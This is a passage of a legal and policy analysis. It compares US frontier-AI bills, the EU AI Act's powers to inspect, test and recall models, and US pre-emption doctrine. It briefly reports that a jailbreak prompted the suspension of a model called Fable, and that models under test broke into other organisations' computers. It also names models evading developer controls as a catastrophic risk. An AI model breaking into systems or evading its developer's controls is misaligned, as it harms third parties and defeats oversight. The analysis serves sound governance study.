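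But the Secretary's power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must already exist or be approaching, but the catastrophe itself may be some way off. A government lawyer could argue that a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks presents that risk as soon as anyone can use it. The developer would reply that "imminent" must add something, or Congress would have left it out. If the courts accepted the government's reading, the Secretary's power might cover a model that solved 14 tasks, provided experts could link the tasks to real attacks.

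The procedure is also much faster than the FDA's for Makena, because section 8 lets the Secretary stop a model before holding the hearing. The bill limits the grounds for stopping a model and the length of the order more strictly than it limits how quickly the Secretary can act.

### How the bill would have applied in June

Section 8(l) would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the provision in much the same terms. An order under any other statute would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be expressly exclusive, whereas in the Menaflex case the D.C. Circuit had to infer that Congress's procedure displaced the FDA's implied power to reconsider.

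However, whether the clause applies depends on the government's stated reason. If officials had said in June that Fable posed an imminent risk of mass death, they would have had to use section 8. If they had said that foreign access to an advanced American technology harmed national security more generally, they could have argued that the clause did not apply. An official with weaker evidence would then have more freedom than one who claimed that a catastrophe was near. A court might reject a pretext, since the clause covers any action based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but it would have to determine the officials' actual reasons.

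A second limit on the bill's protection is that, except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The whole Fable suspension lasted 19 days, less than half the duration of one provisional order. The Secretary could therefore have halted Fable on a preliminary view of the jailbreak, and a court might never have considered whether that view was right.

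Still, Anthropic would have been better off than it was in June. A provisional order must describe the danger, give a preliminary basis, and state what would end the suspension. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the evidence. The Secretary would have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days. The public might have learned little, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

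The bill only partly addresses the complaint about a missing standard. It defines catastrophic risk and requires the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, after public comment. But it doesn't require the Secretary to publish the tests for deciding when a model is too dangerous. A final finding must include a technical assessment that applies the Secretary's published methods only if the Secretary has published relevant ones.

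### A judge before the order

Anthropic has since proposed a stricter limit. On 16 October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. To suspend a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, even if it found an imminent risk, and no other agency could act on its own, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains. The risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

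Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess developers and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule because its models were suspended under an order that no judge approved, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. A judge is independent of the administration, which matters if officials might punish a company they dislike. Federal judges can also act within hours in an emergency, so requiring their approval need not cause much delay when the evidence is clear.

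The difference matters more when the evidence is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act keeps the model off while the two sides argue, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave it on until a judge was persuaded to stop it. Under that draft, officials in June would have had to take their verbal account of the jailbreak to court while Fable remained in use. If that account was weak, the judge might well have refused, and the officials would have had to gather more evidence, much of which only the developer had. The FRONTIER Act suits this situation better because the Secretary can act on a preliminary view and test it at a hearing soon afterwards. Some court review of provisional orders would make the Act fairer to developers.

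The draft also seems narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework called for testing modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. Anthropic says the draft follows the framework, but a failed test is a much lower bar than the draft's imminent risk of more than 50 deaths. A score of 14 might have been enough to stop the model in the example under the framework, but probably not under the draft.

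In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty on developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove it was meeting this duty, and could send government auditors to test its products. This would give the government a greater role in testing than the FRONTIER Act, under which a verifier does the testing. The senators were also debating whether and how to involve federal courts when the government wanted to block a model.

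Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An order from a Secretary or a judge to stop a model would achieve little if the developer had no working way to turn it off.

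### OpenAI's blueprint and the missed deadline

On 2 June OpenAI had published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*. Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, reviewed it line by line. The blueprint would require developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response.

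Under the blueprint, the law would also set a deadline for CAISI's evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The public would therefore bear the consequences of a late evaluation, whereas an Australian offshore operator generally has to wait for a late decision.

Khan mainly objects that such a rule works worst when the agency is busiest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI has 30 days for each evaluation and enough staff to do two at a time. If all five or so frontier developers submit a model in the same week, CAISI finishes two on time, and the other three developers may release theirs without an evaluation. Developers often release models close together to compete, so this could easily happen by accident. A developer that expected a bad result could also wait for a busy week to submit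 its model.

CAISI would have no veto even if it finished on time. If it missed the deadline, the public and the developer would go without information before release, including any recommended safeguards. Liability for severe harms would remain, but Khan points out that a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot undo it.

OpenAI's reason for a deadline has some merit. If CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order in June, a rule that made every developer wait for them could have kept models off the market indefinitely, however safe the models were. Khan accepts that there is value in not letting one government body decide what may be released, but suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That is a better compromise, provided the agency can't keep extending the deadline. Khan adds that, with so few developers, the government could perhaps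 evaluate the models itself more quickly than it could build an industry of licensed private assessors.

The blueprint is less clear about the period after release. It asks for thresholds that determine when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, and for periodic assessments by certified outside organisations. But it doesn't say whether CAISI must finish an evaluation that missed its deadline. A statute could easily require CAISI to finish, and require the developer to keep the model and its test records available until then. Otherwise a missed deadline might leave a model permanently unevaluated.

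### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

| Proposal | Who examines the evidence | Who can stop a model | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier; officials can see its report and supporting materials | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
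| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Circulating since October; apparently not introduced |
| Senate draft | The Commerce Secretary and government auditors | Undecided in September; possibly with a role for the courts | Apparently still in negotiation |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, until its deadline | Nobody through the evaluation | A company proposal |

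The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

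The Democrats won both chambers in November, which strengthened Trahan's position. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Thune and Cruz will lose the majority posts from which they were negotiating the Senate draft. Any bill that passes would still go to President Trump, who suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate.

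On 19 November Trahan published a summary of her revised bill. The original would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The new version would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That article noted on 29 November that she had not yet released the full text. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Neither account mentions a change to the Secretary's emergency powers.

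## The European Union: a presumption of compliance that leaves the data open to inspection

The European Commission already has powers over frontier models, while Congress is still debating new ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can release a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, without asking for approval. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand the evidence behind the company's safety claims, test the model itself and tell the company to take it off the market.

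### What takes the place of acceptance

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists providers' duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a provider to wait for a regulator's decision.

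A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its model meets the Act's obligations, as far as the standard covers them (SpringLex, *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). In EU product law, the authorities can normally rebut this presumption of conformity, but they have to show what is wrong.

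The presumption depends on whether the provider followed the standard. Suppose a standard required providers to run the 50 hacking tasks from the running example on a working test machine. A provider whose machine lost its connection in twelve of them would not have followed the standard, whatever it reported, and would get no presumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could discover this only from the test records, so the presumption gives it a reason to inspect them.

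No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. In the meantime, Article 55 (as reproduced on activeMind.legal) lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Following the code gives a provider less legal protection than following a standard would. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states in its preamble that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding legal act. The code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that signs gets a method the Commission considers adequate and, if something goes wrong, perhaps a smaller fine.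 The Commission could still find the provider in breach of the Act without first rebutting a presumption of conformity.

The amended Act does require approval before sale in one case. Some high-risk AI systems (finished products built on a model) need an outside assessment first. If the same company made the model and the system, the AI Office will be responsible for that assessment and must delegate the work to licensed private bodies. This will mostly concern biometric systems, whose high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

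### What goes into a model report

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code's safety and security chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to send the AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first.

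The model report is close to a safety case. It must describe the model and how people will use it, justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues asked for something similar when they reviewed DeepMind's case. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think something has materially undermined the justification. For its most capable models, it must also normally update the report at least every six months.

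The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is a modest requirement, but it would probably have exposed the fault in the running example. With twelve lost connections in 50 attempts, the chance that five random attempts include none of them is

38/50 × 37/49 × 36/48 × 35/47 × 34/46 ≈ 0.24

So a reader of the five samples would have about a 76% chance of seeing at least one lost connection. With 20 samples, the chance of missing all twelve falls below one in 1,000. This assumes that the developer chose the samples at random, that they show the machine's errors as well as the model's words, and that someone at the AI Office reads them.

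The Code does not provide for the AI Office to approve the report, so a developer that hears nothing after submitting it has no decision to rely on.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission needs less justification to request documents than to use its other powers. Under *Article 91*, it can request the documentation that the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, but it does not have to suspect a breach. The records of the 50 attempts would clearly fall within this power.

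The AI Office can then test the model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation in two situations. The first is when the AI Office wants to check compliance and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is when it wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. In the second situation, it does not have to request documents first.

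The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it. Its testers can get as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. At least on paper, this would answer Seth and Sankarapu's complaint that outside testers could usually only watch a model's behaviour. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests, which should make it harder for the provider to learn the questions and train the next model to answer them.

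If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can only object to the Commission's choice, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the developer hire its own verifier.

The third step is to ask for changes. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with certain obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Strangely, Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately.

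These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses them can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act, refused access to a model, ignored a requested measure, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

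The Commission's implementing regulation lets it take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. The US Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk to do the same under the FRONTIER Act. But the two articles on which the Commission based its regulation cover how to run evaluations and proceedings for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted.

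The regulation sets a fixed time limit only on fines, not on inspecting the evidence or asking for a recall. The Commission must normally impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if the conduct continued. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, not counting time spent in court.

### Would an earlier favourable view get in the way?

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, where its staff and a provider discuss the provider's risk assessment, as a "first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. A developer might leave such a dialogue believing that its 50 tasks had satisfied the AI Office.

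That belief would hardly limit a later request for documents. The developer could say that the information was no longer "necessary", but the AI Office could easily answer by pointing to a report of lost connections. The developer would have a slightly better argument against an evaluation to check compliance, because the AI Office can use one only if the existing information is insufficient, and it had once seemed to find that information sufficient. The AI Office could avoid the argument by investigating systemic risk instead.

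To impose a fine, however, the Commission has to show intention or negligence. A developer that used a test the AI Office had praised could argue that it had been neither dishonest nor careless. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a fine by showing that a lawyer or a national authority had considered their conduct lawful. Reassurance from the AI Office would count for more, since the Office is part of the Commission, which imposes the fines.

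If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a decision. Under Article 6 of the implementing regulation, that decision does not prevent the Commission from reopening them, "including" when the provider breaks its commitments, when the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or when the systemic risk changes significantly. The word "including" means these are only examples, so the Commission could apparently also reopen a case because new staff read the old evidence differently. The NRC could not use its compliance exception against Exelon on that ground.

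The amended AI Act is stricter about reopening cases on AI systems. When a company offers commitments during an investigation of a system and the AI Office makes them binding, the Office may reopen the case on three listed grounds: a material change in the facts, a broken commitment, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the company. The word "including" doesn't introduce the list, so it may be exhaustive, and the AI Office might find it harder to reopen a case about a chatbot than one about the model inside it.

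Under Article 93(3), the Commission can accept a model provider's commitments during a dialogue, make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This leaves a gap if the Commission has not yet opened proceedings, because the rule on reopening closed proceedings does not clearly apply. If the Commission later changed its mind, the provider could rely on the EU courts' general rules on taking back favourable decisions.

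### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirming that this was the first use of the new powers. The requests followed a summer in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

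The Commission sent two sets of requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one about safety and security, which covered outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients.

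Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request, though it must not answer falsely. Article 91 does not give model providers that option, so one that treated the request as optional because of its title would risk a fine.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) adds that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what providers told it. It will need them, because a right to a model's weights is of little use without somewhere to run the model.

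By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, as Arab 48 reports, and could call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a formal evaluation of a model by early December. It is therefore still unknown how hard the AI Office will press a provider that resists.

### Chemicals: one file, two checks

EU chemicals law separates facial review from substantive review more clearly than the AI Act does. Under REACH, a 2006 regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by filing a dossier on the substance's properties and hazards.

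ECHA first has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete and that the company has paid. Under Article 20, this check does not cover "the quality or the adequacy" of the data. If every required element is there, ECHA must issue a registration number. A company that hears no objection within the three weeks can start production. OpenAI's proposal would similarly let developers release a model if the government misses its deadline, but ECHA's deadline applies to a much smaller task.

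ECHA may review the substance of a registration later. Under Article 41, it can examine any registration to see whether the data meet the legal requirements and whether the company had good reasons for leaving out a test. It doesn't need new evidence or a suspicion of fraud to do this. It can then order the company to supply what is missing, including new studies. REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised this minimum to 20% in 2020. Most dossiers may still never be fully checked.

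This arrangement removes most of the argument about finality. Under the law, ECHA issues the number without assessing the data, so a company cannot say that ECHA accepted them. ReGen and Exelon, by contrast, could both point to staff who had considered the evidence. A regulator that receives more AI model reports than it can read could do the same as ECHA by issuing a receipt stating that nobody has yet checked the data.

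REACH is weakest after a dossier fails. ECHA could inspect almost anything, but the regulation as adopted gave it no express power to revoke a registration number because the company's data had failed a compliance check, and the company could usually keep selling while it produced the missing studies. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission proposed giving ECHA the power to revoke registrations on this ground.

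Enforcing a request for data can be slow. ECHA ordered a study from Esso Raffinage, a French oil refiner. The company sent other information instead and argued that it was sufficient. ECHA told the French authorities that Esso had not complied and left the matter to them. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that ECHA had to assess the new information itself, under the formal procedure. A company that responds to an order with substitute information can therefore oblige ECHA to make a second decision before anyone enforces the first. An AI law could avoid this by letting the regulator restrict a model while it considers a disputed response.

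### Taking back a favourable decision

When EU legislation does not say whether an authority can withdraw a decision, the courts apply rules that began with *Algera* in 1957. Algera and four colleagues worked for the Common Assembly, the forerunner of the European Parliament, which had given them permanent posts and pay grades and then tried to withdraw some of these. The treaty had no rule for this, so the judges compared the laws of the six member states. They concluded that an authority cannot in principle withdraw a decision that gives someone individual rights unless the decision was unlawful, in which case it can do so at least within a reasonable time.

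Later judgments refined both parts of this rule. In *Verli-Wallace* (1983), the Court described the ban on withdrawing lawful decisions as a ban on withdrawing them retroactively, that is, as if they had never existed. In *Alpha Steel* (1982), it held that an authority withdrawing an unlawful decision must also consider how far the company had been led to rely on it.

The Court has not defined a reasonable time in months. In *Consorzio Cooperative d'Abruzzo* (1987), the Commission had granted an Italian consortium too much money and cut the grant more than two years later, which the Court ruled was too late. Even a prompt withdrawal can be unlawful. In *De Compte* (1997), the European Parliament had recognised an official's illness as work-related and withdrew that decision within three months. The official still won, because the decision had looked lawful, he had not caused the mistake with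 false or incomplete information, and no public interest outweighed his own.

A company that supplied bad information gets much less protection. In *SNUPAT* (1961), a case about steelmakers' exemptions from a levy on scrap metal, the Court accepted that an authority can retroactively withdraw a decision that relied on false or incomplete information from the beneficiary. This answers, for EU law, a question that the D.C. Circuit left open in the Menaflex case.

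An authority that discovers it was given false information may still let its decision stand. The Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about whether the company could match users' accounts across the two services. EU merger law allows the Commission to revoke an approval based on incorrect information, but the Commission kept this one because it had also considered what would happen if matching were possible, so the false statement had not decided the outcome.

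Suppose the Commission accepted commitments from the developer in the running example and declared that there were no further grounds for action. If the developer had left out the twelve lost connections, the information it gave would have been incomplete, and the Commission could probably withdraw the declaration even if the developer had not known about them. If the Commission had seen the lost connections and misjudged them so badly that its decision was unlawful, it would have to withdraw the decision within a reasonable time and consider how far the developer had relied on it. If the Commission merely came to think that 50 tasks were too few, the decision would have been lawful, and the Commission could not cancel it retroactively.

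The courts' strictest rules apply to retroactive decisions, but a regulator worried about a model seldom needs to make one, because it wants the model off the market from now on. Those rules would best protect the developer against a fine for the months in which it relied on the declaration. The developer could still challenge a recall as disproportionate or as a breach of its legitimate expectations. In EU law, a legitimate expectation requires a precise and unconditional assurance, much as the English doctrine in *Coughlan* does. The developer would then have to persuade the judges that its reliance outweighed public safety. Under these judgments, the Commission can still ask for the test records again, because reading them takes away no one's rights.

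## Acceptance as a defence when people are harmed

The European Commission can ask for a model's test records, but someone injured by the model cannot force the Commission to do so. That person can sue the developer instead. In an American lawsuit, each side can normally demand the other's internal documents, so an injured person can get the evidence without depending on an agency's staffing or its relations with the company. If the regulator's acceptance defeats the claim at the outset, the developer will probably never have to produce the records, which leaves the regulator's own power to reopen the case as the only check.

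In the running example, if criminals used the accepted model to shut down a hospital and the hospital sued, its lawyers would ask for the records of the 50 hacking tasks and find the twelve lost connections. American courts have spent three decades deciding when an agency's acceptance should block this kind of claim, mostly in cases about medical devices.

### Clearance, approval and deceit

Most American injury claims rest on state law, which federal law can override under a doctrine called pre-emption. The medical device statute forbids states to impose requirements on a device "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court treats the duties that juries enforce in injury cases as state requirements. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the FDA's decision about the device set a federal requirement, and whether the duty the patient sues over differs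 from it or adds to it.

Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, as it had the Menaflex. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let her suit go ahead because the FDA had not set any specific requirement for the pacemaker's design. ReGen's clearance would likewise have given the company little protection if a patient had sued.

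*Riegel v. Medtronic* went the other way in 2008. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. This device had full approval, and the Court ruled against Riegel 8–1. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that full approval blocks claims over such things as a device's design, testing, manufacture, labelling and marketing, to the extent that the claims rest on requirements different from the FDA's.

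The Court distinguished the two cases by what the FDA had reviewed. Clearance "is focused on equivalence, not safety" (judgment quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2008), whereas full approval is about safety. The review for full approval is also much longer, and the U.S. Department of Justice described it to the Court as in-depth, but its length alone did not decide the case. The FDA had judged this design safe enough and then forbidden the maker to change it without permission, so a jury that demanded a safer design would have contradicted the agency.

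Justice Scalia, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court (2008), added that juries are badly placed to make such judgments because they see the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, doubted that Congress meant to take away patients' claims in a law passed to make devices safer.

A patient can still sue after *Riegel* if the company broke the FDA's own requirements. But *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) had already ruled out claims that a company deceived the agency. The case concerned bone screws that surgeons used in the spine, a use the FDA had refused to clear. The manufacturer, advised by a consulting firm called Buckman, then obtained clearance for use in arm and leg bones. Injured patients said the two companies had lied about what the screws were really for. The Court threw the claims out because policing fraud on the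 FDA is the FDA's job. It also feared that companies would send the agency far more documents than it needed if any omission could later lead to a jury trial.

The depth of the FDA's review cannot explain *Buckman*, because the agency had only cleared the screws. The outcome depended on who had been deceived, which was the FDA. A patient who benefits from *Lohr* can therefore argue that a device was badly designed, but cannot base a claim on the company's lies to the agency.

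If Congress gave AI acceptances the same effect as device approvals, the hospital could argue that the developer had broken a condition of its acceptance, such as a duty to run every test on a working machine, but it could not sue on the ground that the developer hid the lost connections and that the regulator would otherwise have refused acceptance. Only the regulator could act on that concealment, and after the Menaflex case it would need to check that its statute allowed this.

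### Roundup and the cancer warning

John Durnell used Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The EPA, which approves pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. On 25 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that federal law barred his claim.

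Justice Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, as he had in the Menaflex case when he was an appeal judge. The pesticide statute bars states from adding to federal labelling requirements. In his view, the EPA's approval of a label creates a federal requirement, because the company must then use that label and cannot add a cancer warning without the agency's permission. He called *Riegel* "dispositive".

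Kavanaugh also relied on what the EPA had reviewed. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court had refused to bar all claims by farmers who said a weedkiller had stunted their crops. Kavanaugh pointed out that the EPA had not checked whether that product worked, but that it does check safety thoroughly. Justice Jackson, who dissented with Justice Gorsuch, replied that the main holding in *Bates* did not depend on this. If Kavanaugh is right, an acceptance should block only claims about matters the regulator examined. Parents could then sue over a model's effect on children if an AI regulator had studied the model's hacking skills but not that effect.

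Durnell asked what would happen if new evidence of danger emerged after the EPA had approved a label. Kavanaugh answered that the agency could reopen the matter itself. Companies must report new evidence of harm, and the EPA can demand more data and suspend a registration if a company does not respond. It must review each registration every 15 years, and it can order a new label because of new information or simply a new analysis. Anyone can petition it to act and go to court if it refuses.

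The majority thus treated the FDA's strong power to reopen approvals as a reason to keep claims like Riegel's from juries. It also held that the approval protected the company from Riegel's claim even though the FDA could withdraw that approval on the basis of old evidence.

Kavanaugh's answer depends on the EPA using its powers well. Outsiders can ask judges to review an agency's reasoning, as he said, and in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate after an environmental group sued. But such a case does not compensate anyone who is ill. A later change in the EPA's position might not help people who were already ill either, because Kavanaugh objected to penalising a company retroactively for using the label the law had required.

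Jackson, who disagreed with the majority, relied on a clause in the statute that makes registration "prima facie" evidence that a pesticide complies, which others can rebut, but never a defence to an offence under the Act. If an approved label can still break the federal rule against inadequate warnings, she argued, a state jury should be able to apply the same rule. She pointed out that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that didn't warn that the product could leak onto the user, then fined Monsanto over the omission. Kavanaugh replied that the clause covers only the EPA's own enforcement and does not mention state lawsuits.

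She also argued that lawsuits encourage companies to keep looking for harm after approval. That argument would be stronger for AI, because the developer usually learns first how people are misusing its model. The ruling immediately affects other Roundup users. According to WPLN, experts thought before the decision that a win for Monsanto could greatly reduce its liability in tens of thousands of pending cases.

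*Durnell* suggests that a clause in a federal AI law that stops states from imposing different "requirements" on developers may also block injury claims, even if it never mentions lawsuits. If Congress wants people to be able to sue over an accepted model, it should say so expressly.

Kavanaugh's argument about retroactive punishment may be weaker for AI. Monsanto had to use the approved label, whereas an AI developer could normally add a safeguard after its model was accepted. That would change if the regulator barred developers from altering an accepted model without permission, as the FDA does with approved devices.

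### Illinois SB 3444: protection without a review

In early 2026 Illinois considered giving AI developers legal protection even if no regulator had accepted their safety case. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February, according to PPC Land. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

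To qualify for the bill's protection, the developer had to publish safety and transparency reports. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes these conditions and OpenAI's support for the bill. No regulator had to check whether the reports were true or the tests were any good. Developers would have received protection comparable to that of the device maker in *Riegel*, with less scrutiny than the pacemaker in *Lohr* had received.

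According to BillTrack50, a developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The first option is odd, because following the EU's code of practice does not earn even a presumption of conformity in Europe. The second might have involved some official testing, but a developer could avoid that by publishing its own reports instead.

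The bill would also have protected developers only when the harm was very large. A developer would have faced ordinary lawsuits for carelessly injuring 20 people but not for carelessly injuring 200. Catastrophes may need separate treatment because one could bankrupt the developer and leave most victims unpaid even if they could sue, but that is a better argument for compulsory insurance than for cancelling the victims' claims.

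The exception for recklessness would have given developers little reason to check their evidence. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a risk. If the developer in the running example had seen the twelve lost connections and published a score of four anyway, the hospital might have been able to prove recklessness. If nobody at the company had opened the records, the developer would probably have been careless rather than reckless, and SB 3444 would have protected it once the damage passed $1 billion.

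Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reports that the company supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable when a model seriously harmed a child. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass.

The bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February and does not appear to have got any further. In July the governor instead signed SB 315, the Illinois law that will require annual outside audits. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The Legal Examiner points out that it does not give people harmed by AI a new way to sue.

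### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In 2025 its author replaced the whole text with a plan for certifying AI models. The successive versions collected by CalMatters gave certification less and less weight in court:

| Version | Who would do the checking | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
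| First AI version (2025) | A private body designated by the Attorney General | Certification is a defence |
| Next version | The same | The court presumes reasonable care until the injured person shows otherwise |
| First version with IVOs | An IVO designated by a new state commission | The official summary no longer mentions a defence or presumption |
| Enacted version (September 2026) | An IVO designated by a state agency, if the developer hires one | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

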